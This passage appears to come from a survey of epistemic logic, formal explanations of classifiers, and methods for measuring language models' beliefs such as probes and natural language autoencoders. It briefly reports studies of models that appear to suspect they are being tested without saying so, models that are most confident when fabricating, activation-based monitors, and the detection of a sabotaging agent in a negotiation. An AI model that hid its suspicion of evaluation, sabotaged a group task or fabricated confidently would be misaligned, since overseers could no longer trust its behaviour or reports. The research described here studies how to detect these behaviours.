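This theorem makes a practical difference. DiCE, a widely used tool, searches for a single altered input with a different output. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed abductive explanations for DiCE's suggestions on tree ensembles, 23% of the explanations left out at least one change DiCE had suggested.

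The experiments measured the computation needed to explain 3,755 predictions on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, using a laptop and a limit of five minutes per prediction. The tree ensembles had 50 trees per class, each three or four levels deep. The neural networks had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons, and at most 1,121 parameters.

| Type of explanation | Tree ensembles: mean (median) seconds | Neural networks: mean (median) seconds |
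|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 1.53 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| Contrastive | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 2.10 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.08) |
| All closest inputs | at least 51.87 (2.17) | not tested |

The search for all closest inputs timed out on 428 predictions, or 11%. One completed search found 17,697 closest inputs. DiCE averaged 0.48 seconds on tree ensembles, faster than the conjunctive method, but it guarantees nothing beyond the one input it returns.

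The conjunctive guarantee was much stronger for trees than for networks. On tree ensembles, an average of 58% of the features could take any value, or 49% excluding features the model never uses. On neural networks, only 17% of the features were free, and 22% of the explanations covered a single input, so they guaranteed no more than DiCE does. Choosing a better input in step 1 reduced that share to 12%.

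These networks are also tiny by current standards. *FAME* (2026) reports explanations for a ResNet, a much larger image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Exact methods are intractable for a network that size, so FAME uses an approximation and measures how far its explanations could be from minimal. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), every method that guarantees sufficient and minimal explanations depends on verification queries that "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". The case for solvers is therefore strongest for tree ensembles and small networks trained on tables of data.

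### Properties that cannot hold together

Leaving the recipient out of the account also makes it possible to prove general limits on explanation. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and a case and returns sets of feature values. They list nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Every other combination is possible if it respects a few logical implications between the properties.

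One impossible combination consists of these three:

- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: an explanation mentions only values that the case does not already have.
- Strong Validity: everyone who has the values in the explanation gets a different decision.

Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a permanent job and a good income, and it refuses a woman who has the job but not the income. "A good income" violates Strong Validity, because the lender also refuses people who have a good income and no job. "A good income and a permanent job" violates Novelty, because she already has the job. No other explanation meets both requirements, so an explainer that must satisfy both can't return one. Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid this conflict because they don't have to satisfy Novelty and can mention what has to stay the same.

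Another conflict arises if a lender wants everyone with the same decision to get the same explanations, and wants each explanation to cite only facts about the person receiving it. The three-feature program approves an applicant who has only a guarantor, and another who has only a job and a sufficient income. These two applicants have no feature value in common, so only an empty explanation could apply to both.

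Amgoud and Cooper also prove that the nine properties distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation. The examples below use the refused applicant, again with income as a yes-or-no feature.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | nobody without these values gets this decision | having no guarantor | no |
| Sceptical necessary reason | changing these values of this case alters the decision, whatever the new values are | having too low an income | no |
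| Global sufficient reason | nobody with these values gets this decision | a permanent job and a sufficient income | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, using only values new to this case | a guarantor | no |
| Credulous sufficient reason | putting these new values into this case alters the decision | a sufficient income | yes |

Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers produce credulous sufficient reasons, the least demanding type. When features have more than two values, contrastive explanations guarantee only that some change in those features would alter the decision, and Amgoud and Cooper judge them to be of no use to a human user. That seems too harsh, because an applicant who learns that her income alone could have changed the decision has learned something, even if she does not yet know that £31,000 is too little.

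### Who has the model

Amgoud and Cooper's framework gives everyone who asks about the same case the same explanations, because its explainer takes no information about the recipient as input. This matters for some recipients but not others.

An auditor with full access to the model does not need the knowledge operator K to find out whether a decision was biased. Liu and Lorini prove that a decision is biased if and only if it has a contrastive explanation consisting only of protected features, such as sex. The auditor can check this with one solver query that holds all the unprotected features fixed and tests whether the output can change. The result does not depend on what she or anyone else knew beforehand, so the objection to K succeeds in her case.

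An outsider studying a proprietary system has no formula to give the solver. She might be able to submit test applications, but she would have to try every combination of the other features to confirm that certain features guarantee a refusal. With thirty other yes-or-no features, that means about a billion applications. If she tries fewer, several possible classifiers may fit her results.

Suppose the refused applicant knows that the lender's rule is either that a guarantor is always enough or that a guarantor is enough only for people with a permanent job. Under both rules, her low income and lack of a guarantor explain the refusal, so she knows an abductive explanation. But she does not know whether a guarantor would still get her the loan if she left her job. The lender has the program, so it can settle this with a solver.

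Ordinary logic can handle her uncertainty too. We can use a solver to check whether an explanation is correct under every rule compatible with her evidence, so the symbol K is dispensable. However, somebody still has to specify which rules are compatible with her evidence, and Liu and Lorini use exactly that set of rules to interpret K.

The lender could also compute an explanation and send it to her, but she would have to take it on trust because checking it requires the program. The lender would have to choose which explanation to send, and applicants in the German credit data had 59 abductive explanations on average. If she wants to reapply, the lender may need only a list of the features she can change to choose a suitable contrastive explanation. But to tell her something new, the lender needs some record of what she already knows.

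The choice also lets the lender be selective. In the earlier example of the woman who rents her apartment, if she was unemployed, her rejection had two abductive explanations: that she had no job, and that she was a woman without a property. Both are correct and minimal, so a lender that mentioned only the job would give her an explanation with a full formal guarantee, and she would not find out that the program uses her sex.

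## The case for measuring a neural network's beliefs instead of ascribing them

Solvers that give exact explanations do not yet scale to the largest neural networks. Ascribing knowledge from outside is also harder for such a network than for a thermostat, because training sets its weights and nobody decides what its internal states correspond to. Some researchers therefore try to measure a network's beliefs by examining its internals and testing its behaviour. Most of this work concerns language models, neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

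The definition of knowledge for interpreted systems is little help with a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France". If Paris is the capital in every run the observer includes, the network knows this, but so does a thermostat. For a more useful answer, the observer would have to add runs in which France has a different capital. They would then have to work out what the network would have learned from the texts people wrote in each run, which nobody can do for a large network.

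### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work for language models. To learn whether a person thinks p is more likely than q, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if p is true and a dollar if q is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can see every number the network computes, change any of them, and run the network again from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

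Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a system that only predicts sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Similarly, a network might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

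A way to measure beliefs would also help check explanations. Suppose a language model interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. It might rely on a candidate's race or gender but cite other reasons, and an employer who reads only those reasons would not find out.

### What a probe reads

A probe is a separate program, usually a small one, that tries to read some property of a sentence from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the sentence. To build a probe for truth, a researcher takes these steps:

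1. Collect sentences that are known to be true or false.
2. Run each sentence through the network and record the activations at one layer for the last token, as a list of numbers h.
3. Fit the probe to predict "true" or "false" from h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where w and b are numbers set in training, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The probe's only input is the activations h, so if it succeeds, they must contain something that separates the true test sentences from the false ones. That something need not be their truth. Suppose h consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the city is the country's capital and −1 if it isn't. The second is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not".

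| Sentence | h | Correct answer | Output of a probe that reads only the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | (1, 1) | true | true |
| Rome is the capital of France. | (−1, 1) | false | false |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | (1, −1) | false | true |
| Rome is not the capital of France. | (−1, −1) | true | false |

This probe is always right on affirmative sentences and always wrong on negated ones. Training a linear probe on all four sentences would not help, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the other two points. The activations still determine which sentences are true, because the product of the two numbers is positive exactly when the sentence is true. A failed probe therefore does not show that the network lacks the information.

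Real probes have failed in a similar way. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes failed to generalise even after some training on other negated sentences.

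### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards. The better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Only one of the standards, coherence, resembles the axioms for the belief operator B.

| Standard | What it requires | Counterpart in the logic of B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true on plain facts that the network should have learned. | None, since B allows beliefs to be false |
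| Coherence | The beliefs are roughly consistent, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations with "and", "or" and "not". | D (consistency) and closure, both without exceptions |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the beliefs works for different subjects. | None, since B does not depend on how an agent stores its beliefs |
| Use | The network relies on the representation when it produces its output. | None, since the axioms do not connect belief with action |

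Conversely, the standards have no counterpart to positive and negative introspection, because none of them concerns what a network believes about its own beliefs.

A network's degrees of belief can also be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, while the beliefs we ascribe to it violate the axioms. Suppose we count a network as believing any statement to which it gives a probability of at least 0.9, and it gives two independent statements p and q a probability of 0.9 each. It then believes p and believes q, but it does not believe p ∧ q, because coherence requires it to give p ∧ q a probability of 0.81. This violates a theorem of the logic, (B p ∧ B q) → B(p ∧ q).

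Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can have false beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the network performs well and because an interpreter has to begin by assuming that some beliefs are true. Someone trying to understand a foreign language assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but not necessarily about monetary policy. A method that works on easy cases could later reveal false beliefs. However, true statements about settled facts also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, so the probe may have found one of those instead of truth.

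Researchers can test whether a network's beliefs are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities that a coherent network gives to "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) based a method for finding beliefs on constraints of this kind. But the truths of any possible world are consistent with each other, so researchers cannot use coherence alone to identify the world that the network takes to be actual.

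The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating a model's activations on true sentences from those on false ones sometimes differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence that the models had no single representation of truth, and think better methods might find one.

To test whether a network uses a belief, a researcher has to intervene, because a probe may succeed by finding information that never affects the network's output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered its activations along the direction thought to represent truth, and checked how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest extending this to ordinary decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into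 the rain. If pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. But there is no general test for use, since the effect of a belief depends on what else drives the output. For example, true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, even though the two give different answers.

### Can language models reason about knowledge?

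Other researchers have tested only models' answers. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 true sentences on ten subjects and a slightly altered, false version of each. They used these 1,000 sentences in 13 question templates to make 13,000 questions, which they asked 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families.

One template was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not p is true. The models averaged 92.1% accuracy when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false. For instance, GPT-4o responded that it could not determine whether a user believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, although the user had just stated that belief. When the false belief was James's or Mary's instead of the user's, the models averaged 80.7%.

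The higher score for James and Mary suggests that the models could often separate belief from fact, but that something about a user's own mistake interfered. Perhaps their developers had trained them to correct users' misconceptions. The models also had trouble with nested knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows that p", which implies that p is true. All these models are now old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

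*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) used harder questions based on the muddy children puzzle. In the standard version, every child sees all the others, and a formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy and the announcement is that at least q are, the muddy children first know their own state in round k − q + 1. A model can apply this formula without tracking what anybody knows.

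The formula fails if the children see only some of the others. Suppose Ada sees Bea and Cal, Bea sees only Cal, and Cal sees nobody. All three know who sees whom. Only Bea is muddy, and their mother announces that at least one child is muddy.

1. By the formula, Bea should know in round 1. But she can't see Ada, who might be the muddy one, so nobody knows.
2. If only Ada had been muddy, she would have seen two clean faces and known. Her silence rules this out.
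3. Bea can see that Cal is clean. She has now ruled out that Ada alone is muddy, so in round 2 she knows that she is muddy herself.

Gabay and colleagues wrote a solver that lists the possible worlds and deletes those that conflict with each round of answers. They used it to find the correct answers to the irregular puzzles and used the formula for the standard ones. Each of the 1,400 puzzles had ten agents, one of whom was the model. Half the puzzles used the standard arrangement and half used a random one. The puzzles used three classic stories and four new ones, such as one about gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. The question was always about the first round in which the model could work out its own state, so "I don't know" was never correct.

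The table gives macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to puzzles whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Standard, classic stories | Standard, new stories | Irregular, classic stories | Irregular, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
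| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The models did about as well on the standard puzzles when the stories were new, so they had not just memorised the old ones. Because the models did worse on irregular puzzles, Gabay and colleagues conclude that they mostly matched problems to familiar patterns. That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that irregular puzzles also take more work, and a model that reasoned properly but could not complete the extra work would do worse too.

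Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the standard muddy children puzzle, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The prompt told models to answer first and explain afterwards, which probably disadvantaged models that did not reason privately before answering. The results may not carry over to the models of late 2026, which the study does not cover. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one of these, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

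A model's ability to reason about knowledge is separate from whether epistemic logic correctly describes the model. A thermostat satisfies S5 under the interpreted-systems definition but cannot solve a puzzle about knowledge. A model could solve every such puzzle and still have inconsistent beliefs about geography, as a good logician might. Failure on the puzzles is still relevant to both questions. The answer follows from the prompt, so a logically omniscient agent that had read the prompt would know it. The possible-worlds definition therefore ascribes knowledge of the answer to GPT-5 even when GPT-5 gets it wrong, and in those cases the ascribed knowledge does not predict its behavior.

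### What text alone can reveal

One could also ask a model how sure it is. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, did this with four families of open models and found that the models were most confident when they made things up. They measured this with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give an AUC of 0.5, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.28 to 0.36.

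Mason and Anand also prove limits on what text can reveal, using indistinguishable worlds. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion in a world where the study exists and decline to answer in a world where it doesn't. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, it gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. To be honest at least 90% of the time in each, it would have to report the conclusion with probability at least 0.9 and decline with probability at least 0.9, which is impossible. Access to documents could let the model tell the worlds apart, but training would not teach it to do so if its supervisor saw the same text in both worlds and lacked the resources to check it.

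The proof is sound but assumes that the same network is present in both worlds. In practice, if a network were trained in a world where the study exists, the study might have been in its training data, and the network would then have different weights. Real text also carries some evidence of whether an answer is true. Answer length separated true answers from fabrications with an AUC of 0.63, and combinations of such clues reached at most 0.70. A measure of the network's uncertainty over each next token did somewhat better, at 0.757, but it was misleading for citations because the models' uncertainty was lower for fake citations than for real ones.

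### Translating activations into text

A probe usually answers one fixed question, such as whether a sentence is true. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible kind, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training requires examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of this need by training two models together, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

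- The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of it.
- The reconstructor receives only z and tries to recover h.

Training reduces the average squared distance between h and its reconstruction. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that the score depends on reconstruction because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so the description can't be checked directly. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

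An experiment with a rhyme comes close to testing for use. Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions of its activations already mentioned a rabbit at the end of this line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the second line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

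They also used the method to look for signs that Claude believed somebody was testing it but didn't say so. They could not check these readings against the truth because "the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Instead, they checked whether the readings varied as expected. The signs appeared more often in tests than in conversations with real users, and less often when the tests were more realistic.

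The descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four versions of the tool that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate model given only a description picked the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

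When Lek and colleagues retrained the tool on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They point out that training rewards whatever helps recover the activation, whether or not it is true. Training can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is still zero and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, does reward such partial information, and unsupported claims increased less during its training.

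A claim that contradicts the text may still describe the model correctly, because beliefs can be false. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A check against the message would count a claim that the user was Russian as unsupported, although it helped to explain the answer. The figures from Lek and colleagues are therefore better evidence of how accurately a description reflects the text than of how accurately it reflects the model's beliefs.

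The verbaliser might also merely rewrite the text that the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, so they were not just copying, though the hints might have helped. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports descriptions that reflected the verbaliser's own processing instead of the studied model's. As with probes, a failure is hard to interpret. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that the verbaliser may fail even when the activation contains the information.

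Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that the team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work with nearer benefits. One reason is concern that models increasingly reason without writing out the steps. Translating a network's internal states into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses this approach in some of its working monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

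### Why measurement still needs a definition

Defenders of epistemic logic can reply that nobody can measure beliefs without deciding what counts as a belief. Even the negation test relies on the logic's axiom D, which rules out believing both a claim and its negation. If a probe labels both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation as true, it cannot be reading the beliefs of an agent that obeys D.

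The logic also helps specify what a probe should be able to output. Like the robot that could not see the lock, an agent can believe that the number of stars is even or odd without believing that it is even or believing that it is odd. A probe that must label every sentence true or false cannot represent this agent, so the probe needs a third output or a probability.

The choice of logic can change what a measurement means. Suppose a probe finds that a network believes p and p → q, but not q. By the closure principle, no agent has such beliefs, so a researcher would suspect the probe or doubt that the network has beliefs at all. The logic of belief bases allows this result, because the network may not have drawn the conclusion yet. The researcher could let the network reason for longer and probe it again. If the probe now finds that it believes q, belief bases describe the network better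 than B does.

Epistemic logic does not determine where in a network to look for beliefs, or how many violations of its axioms would rule out calling a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the second question as a matter of degree. Their answer depends on how much attributing beliefs to the network helps to explain and predict what it does, which is much the same test McCarthy applied to thermostats.

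## Where the formal model comes from and what it costs to compute with

We can use epistemic logic to work out what an agent knows only after someone has specified the possible worlds and which of them the agent cannot tell apart. In the examples so far, the modeller stated both. The robot had four worlds, the conference paper's author had nineteen possible classifiers, and the rescue robot knew the commander's whole map. Someone who prefers solvers or probes may doubt that anyone could write such a model for a real AI system. The model might be wrong, and even a correct one might be too large to compute with.

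### Three ways to get a model

A designer can write the formal model by hand, as with MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), the user lists each agent's possible local states and actions, the rules for choosing an action, and the rules for how its state changes. MCMAS checks formulas about knowledge and time against this description, not against the system itself.

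Such descriptions are hard to write when agents see different things. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander 2017) gives the example of a father who phones a post office to ask whether his daughter's birthday present is there. The model needs one event for each possible answer ("yes", "no" and "I don't know"). It also needs a fourth event, in which nothing happens, to represent the view of an employee at another post office who has no idea that he is phoning. Someone standing beside the father hears the question but not the answer, so she cannot tell the first three events apart. Bolander calls designing these models "far from a trivial matter".

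Language models can draft formal descriptions, but not yet reliably. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking what language-model agents do in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from natural language into a standard planning language had the right meaning. A checker that uses a wrong translation can approve a plan that breaks the rule the user intended.

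An engineer can also derive a model from a program's code. Most programs have too many states to list, so she has to group them. The thermostat, for example, switches the heat on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If her model records temperatures only in two-degree bands, such as 20 to 22, it allows the heat to be on at 21.5 degrees. The thermostat in the model then doesn't know that the room is below 21 degrees when the heat is on, although the real one does.

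The third way is to learn the model from records of the system's behaviour, but those records may omit something that can happen. If the thermostat's sensor never stuck while the engineer was collecting data, her model will contain no run in which it sticks.

### A true formula about the wrong model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that standard epistemic logic assumes the modeller's basic facts are the only facts for the agent. In its example, Zoe can hear a yard but not see it, and she wants to feed the hens only if there is no dog. A hen always clucks and the dog never barks. If "hen" and "dog" are the only facts, there are four worlds, and Zoe can tell whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

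Suppose a feeding robot with a microphone and no camera is in Zoe's position. The yard contains a hen and no dog, and the robot stays indoors. In the four-world model, ¬K(¬*dog*) is true, so we explain that the robot stayed in because it did not know whether there was a dog. But the modeller did not know that the dog wears a bell, which the robot would have heard. The robot knew there was no dog, and it stayed in because its battery was flat. The explanation is therefore false even though the formula is true in the model, and buying the robot a camera would not get the hens fed.

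Suppose the modeller adds the bell but assumes that it never comes off. One day the dog loses its bell, and the robot goes out and meets the dog. In the model, silence rules out every world with a dog, so K(¬*dog*) is true and we explain that the robot went out because it knew there was no dog. This explanation is false, because there was a dog. The principle that knowledge is true does not prevent this mistake, because it guarantees only that whatever the robot knows at a world in the model is true at that world, and the actual world is not in the model.

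Adding worlds to a model can only remove knowledge of plain facts, because each fact then has to hold in more worlds, and leaving worlds out can only create it. If a model has too many worlds, we can therefore trust it when it implies that an agent knows a plain fact, but not when it implies ignorance. If it has too few, we can trust only what it implies about ignorance. An engineer who groups states too coarsely could safely show that a bidder knows when the first bid came in, but not that she is ignorant of who made it. Checking a privacy requirement means showing ignorance, so it needs a model that errs by leaving worlds out.

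### What the computations cost

Even with a correct model, the amount of computation depends on the task. The simplest task is to check a formula against a model that lists every world. A program works out the truth values of the formula's smallest parts at every world, then those of the next smallest, and so on. It marks K p true at a world if p is true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the model.

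Satisfiability is harder, because the program has to find out whether any model makes the formula true. A designer faces this problem when checking whether her requirements are consistent. The problem becomes harder still when formulas can include common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Epistemic planning asks for a sequence of actions that leads to a given state of knowledge. An example is finding messages that would let an applicant know why the lender refused her without revealing her income to anyone else. The difficulty of solving such a problem depends mainly on the actions' preconditions, which can differ in modal depth. "The door is locked" has modal depth 0, "Bob knows that the door is locked" has modal depth 1, and "Alice knows that Bob knows that the door is locked" has modal depth 2.

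| Task | Restrictions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | one agent, S5 or KD45 | NP-complete, the same as for ordinary propositional logic |
| Satisfiability | two or more agents | PSPACE-complete (polynomial memory) |
| Satisfiability | two or more agents, common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete (exponential time) |
| Model checking | K only, all worlds written out | polynomial time |
| Model checking | formulas that also describe events such as the phone call | at least as hard as any PSPACE problem |
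| Planning | only simple actions such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
| Planning | preconditions of depth 0, actions change only knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning | preconditions and effects of depth 0 | decidable |
| Planning | one S5 agent, preconditions of depth 1, actions change only knowledge | decidable |
| Planning | two or more agents, preconditions of depth 1, actions change only knowledge | undecidable |

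The row on events comes from *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018), which proves that the problem is this hard with two agents, or even with one if the model leaves open which world is actual.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Researchers already knew that planning was undecidable with preconditions of depth 2. The case in the last row was open until Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled it using a puzzle about dominoes. Each domino has one string of digits on top and another below. The task is to lay dominoes in a row, using as many copies of each as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, 0/01 followed by 10/0 spells 010 on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether such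 a row exists.

In the proof, each domino becomes an action that lengthens two chains of worlds, one for the top line and one for the bottom. Other actions then remove matching digits from the ends of the chains. The goal is to remove both chains, so a plan exists exactly when the dominoes have a solution. An algorithm that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether the dominoes have a solution.

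*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) uses a more familiar story in which models also keep growing. Two generals can defeat an enemy only by attacking together, and they communicate through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The model starts with two worlds, one in which general A has decided to attack at dawn and one in which he hasn't. If the messenger reaches general B, there are three worlds, because A doesn't know that the messenger arrived. If B's reply reaches A, there are four. Each further message that arrives adds another world, but the plan to attack never becomes common knowledge.

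To make planning decidable, Burigana and colleagues add an axiom: if one agent knows that a second knows p, then the second knows that the first knows p. The axiom limits how many worlds a model can need. It suits teams whose members act and communicate in full view of each other, but it rules out the generals' case, because after the first delivery B knows that A knows about the attack, while A does not know that B knows. It would also rule out many cases where a system sends a user an explanation and can't tell whether she has read it.

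These results concern the worst case, and a particular problem may still be easy. The rescue robot's planner avoided the difficulty because its designers restricted the messages and beliefs it could represent.

### How many worlds a checker can handle

Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. If an agent is uncertain about n binary features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and if it is also uncertain about which two-output classifier of those features is in use, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible classifiers.

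| Binary features | Possible inputs | Possible classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | a number with over 300 million digits |

The largest datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used to test their solvers have 60 features. A computer that examined a billion inputs per second would need more than 36 years to go through every possible input with that many features. Text has far more possible inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

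Practical checkers therefore avoid listing states one by one. Symbolic checkers use compact diagrams to represent whole sets of states, which works well if the system is regular. *ATL*AS* (2025) compares explicit listing with the symbolic method in a tool that checks what agents can bring about. The explicit version took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic one took less than an hour and a half on a model with over three million.

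A common test for knowledge is the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group of diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. Each neighbouring pair tosses a coin, so 36 diners have about 69 billion combinations of tosses. In *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020), the model checker MCMAS handled 32 or 36 diners within five hours but gave no result for 30 or 34 after twelve, so the number of diners alone did not determine whether it would finish. The paper's own tool, KPNer, handled larger groups.

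Sometimes a theorem makes the large model unnecessary. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that MCMAS could not finish building a model of 90 identical robots within an hour. For robots of this type, however, checking a system of two is enough to give the answer for any number, and that check took less than a tenth of a second. The theorem helps with fleets of identical machines but not with a single large network.

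### Learning which worlds are accessible

Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, try to learn part of the model from data. Their networks replace the usual yes-or-no relation between worlds with a weight A(w, v) between 0 and 1, which indicates how much world v matters at world w. Leaving aside some smoothing and the use of upper and lower bounds, the degree to which "necessarily p" is true at w is the smallest value of

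1 − A(w, v) + (the degree to which p is true at v)

over all worlds v, with a maximum of 1. Depending on the application, "necessarily" can mean "the agent knows", "the agent believes", "it ought to be" or "it will always be".

In the example of the robot that cannot see the lock, the door is locked in w1 and unlocked in w2. If the weight A(w1, w2) is 1, the smallest value is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the robot does not know at w1 that the door is locked. If the weight is 0.3, the robot knows this to degree 0.7. If the weight is 0, w2 has no effect and the robot knows it completely. Training adjusts the weights to reduce contradictions between the data and the rules the analyst supplied.

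In one of the four experiments, "necessarily" concerns belief. Six copies of a language model, one of them a saboteur, negotiated a budget. The network learned how far each agent should trust the others, and it gave little trust to agents that contradicted themselves. When the saboteur was subtle, the network identified it in 12 of 15 runs, while a language model that read the transcript identified it in 3. But the ready-made component that scored each statement for agreement with the budget identified it in 13 runs without the network. Sulc and Naddour therefore credit the improvement to that component and not to the modal logic.

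Another experiment tested whether a learned relation was correct. The network was given 60 colourings of a hidden graph with 16 points, in which connected points always had different colours. It recovered all 11 connections and added no false ones. The network successfully learned the relation from data, but the relation had nothing to do with what anybody knew. With fewer or more similar colourings, two unconnected points might never have shared a colour, and the network could have wrongly connected them.

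The other two experiments were about wear in jet engines and the order of sentences in stories. The network predicted engine failure slightly less accurately than logistic regression, a much simpler method, scoring 0.980 out of 1 compared with 0.988.

These networks use modal operators, and a person can inspect the relation they learn. But the analyst has to choose the worlds and the rules, so this method would not have revealed the dog's bell. The learned relation also need not satisfy the principles of S5. Sulc and Naddour measure such properties after training but do not enforce them.

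### Checking language-model agents as they run

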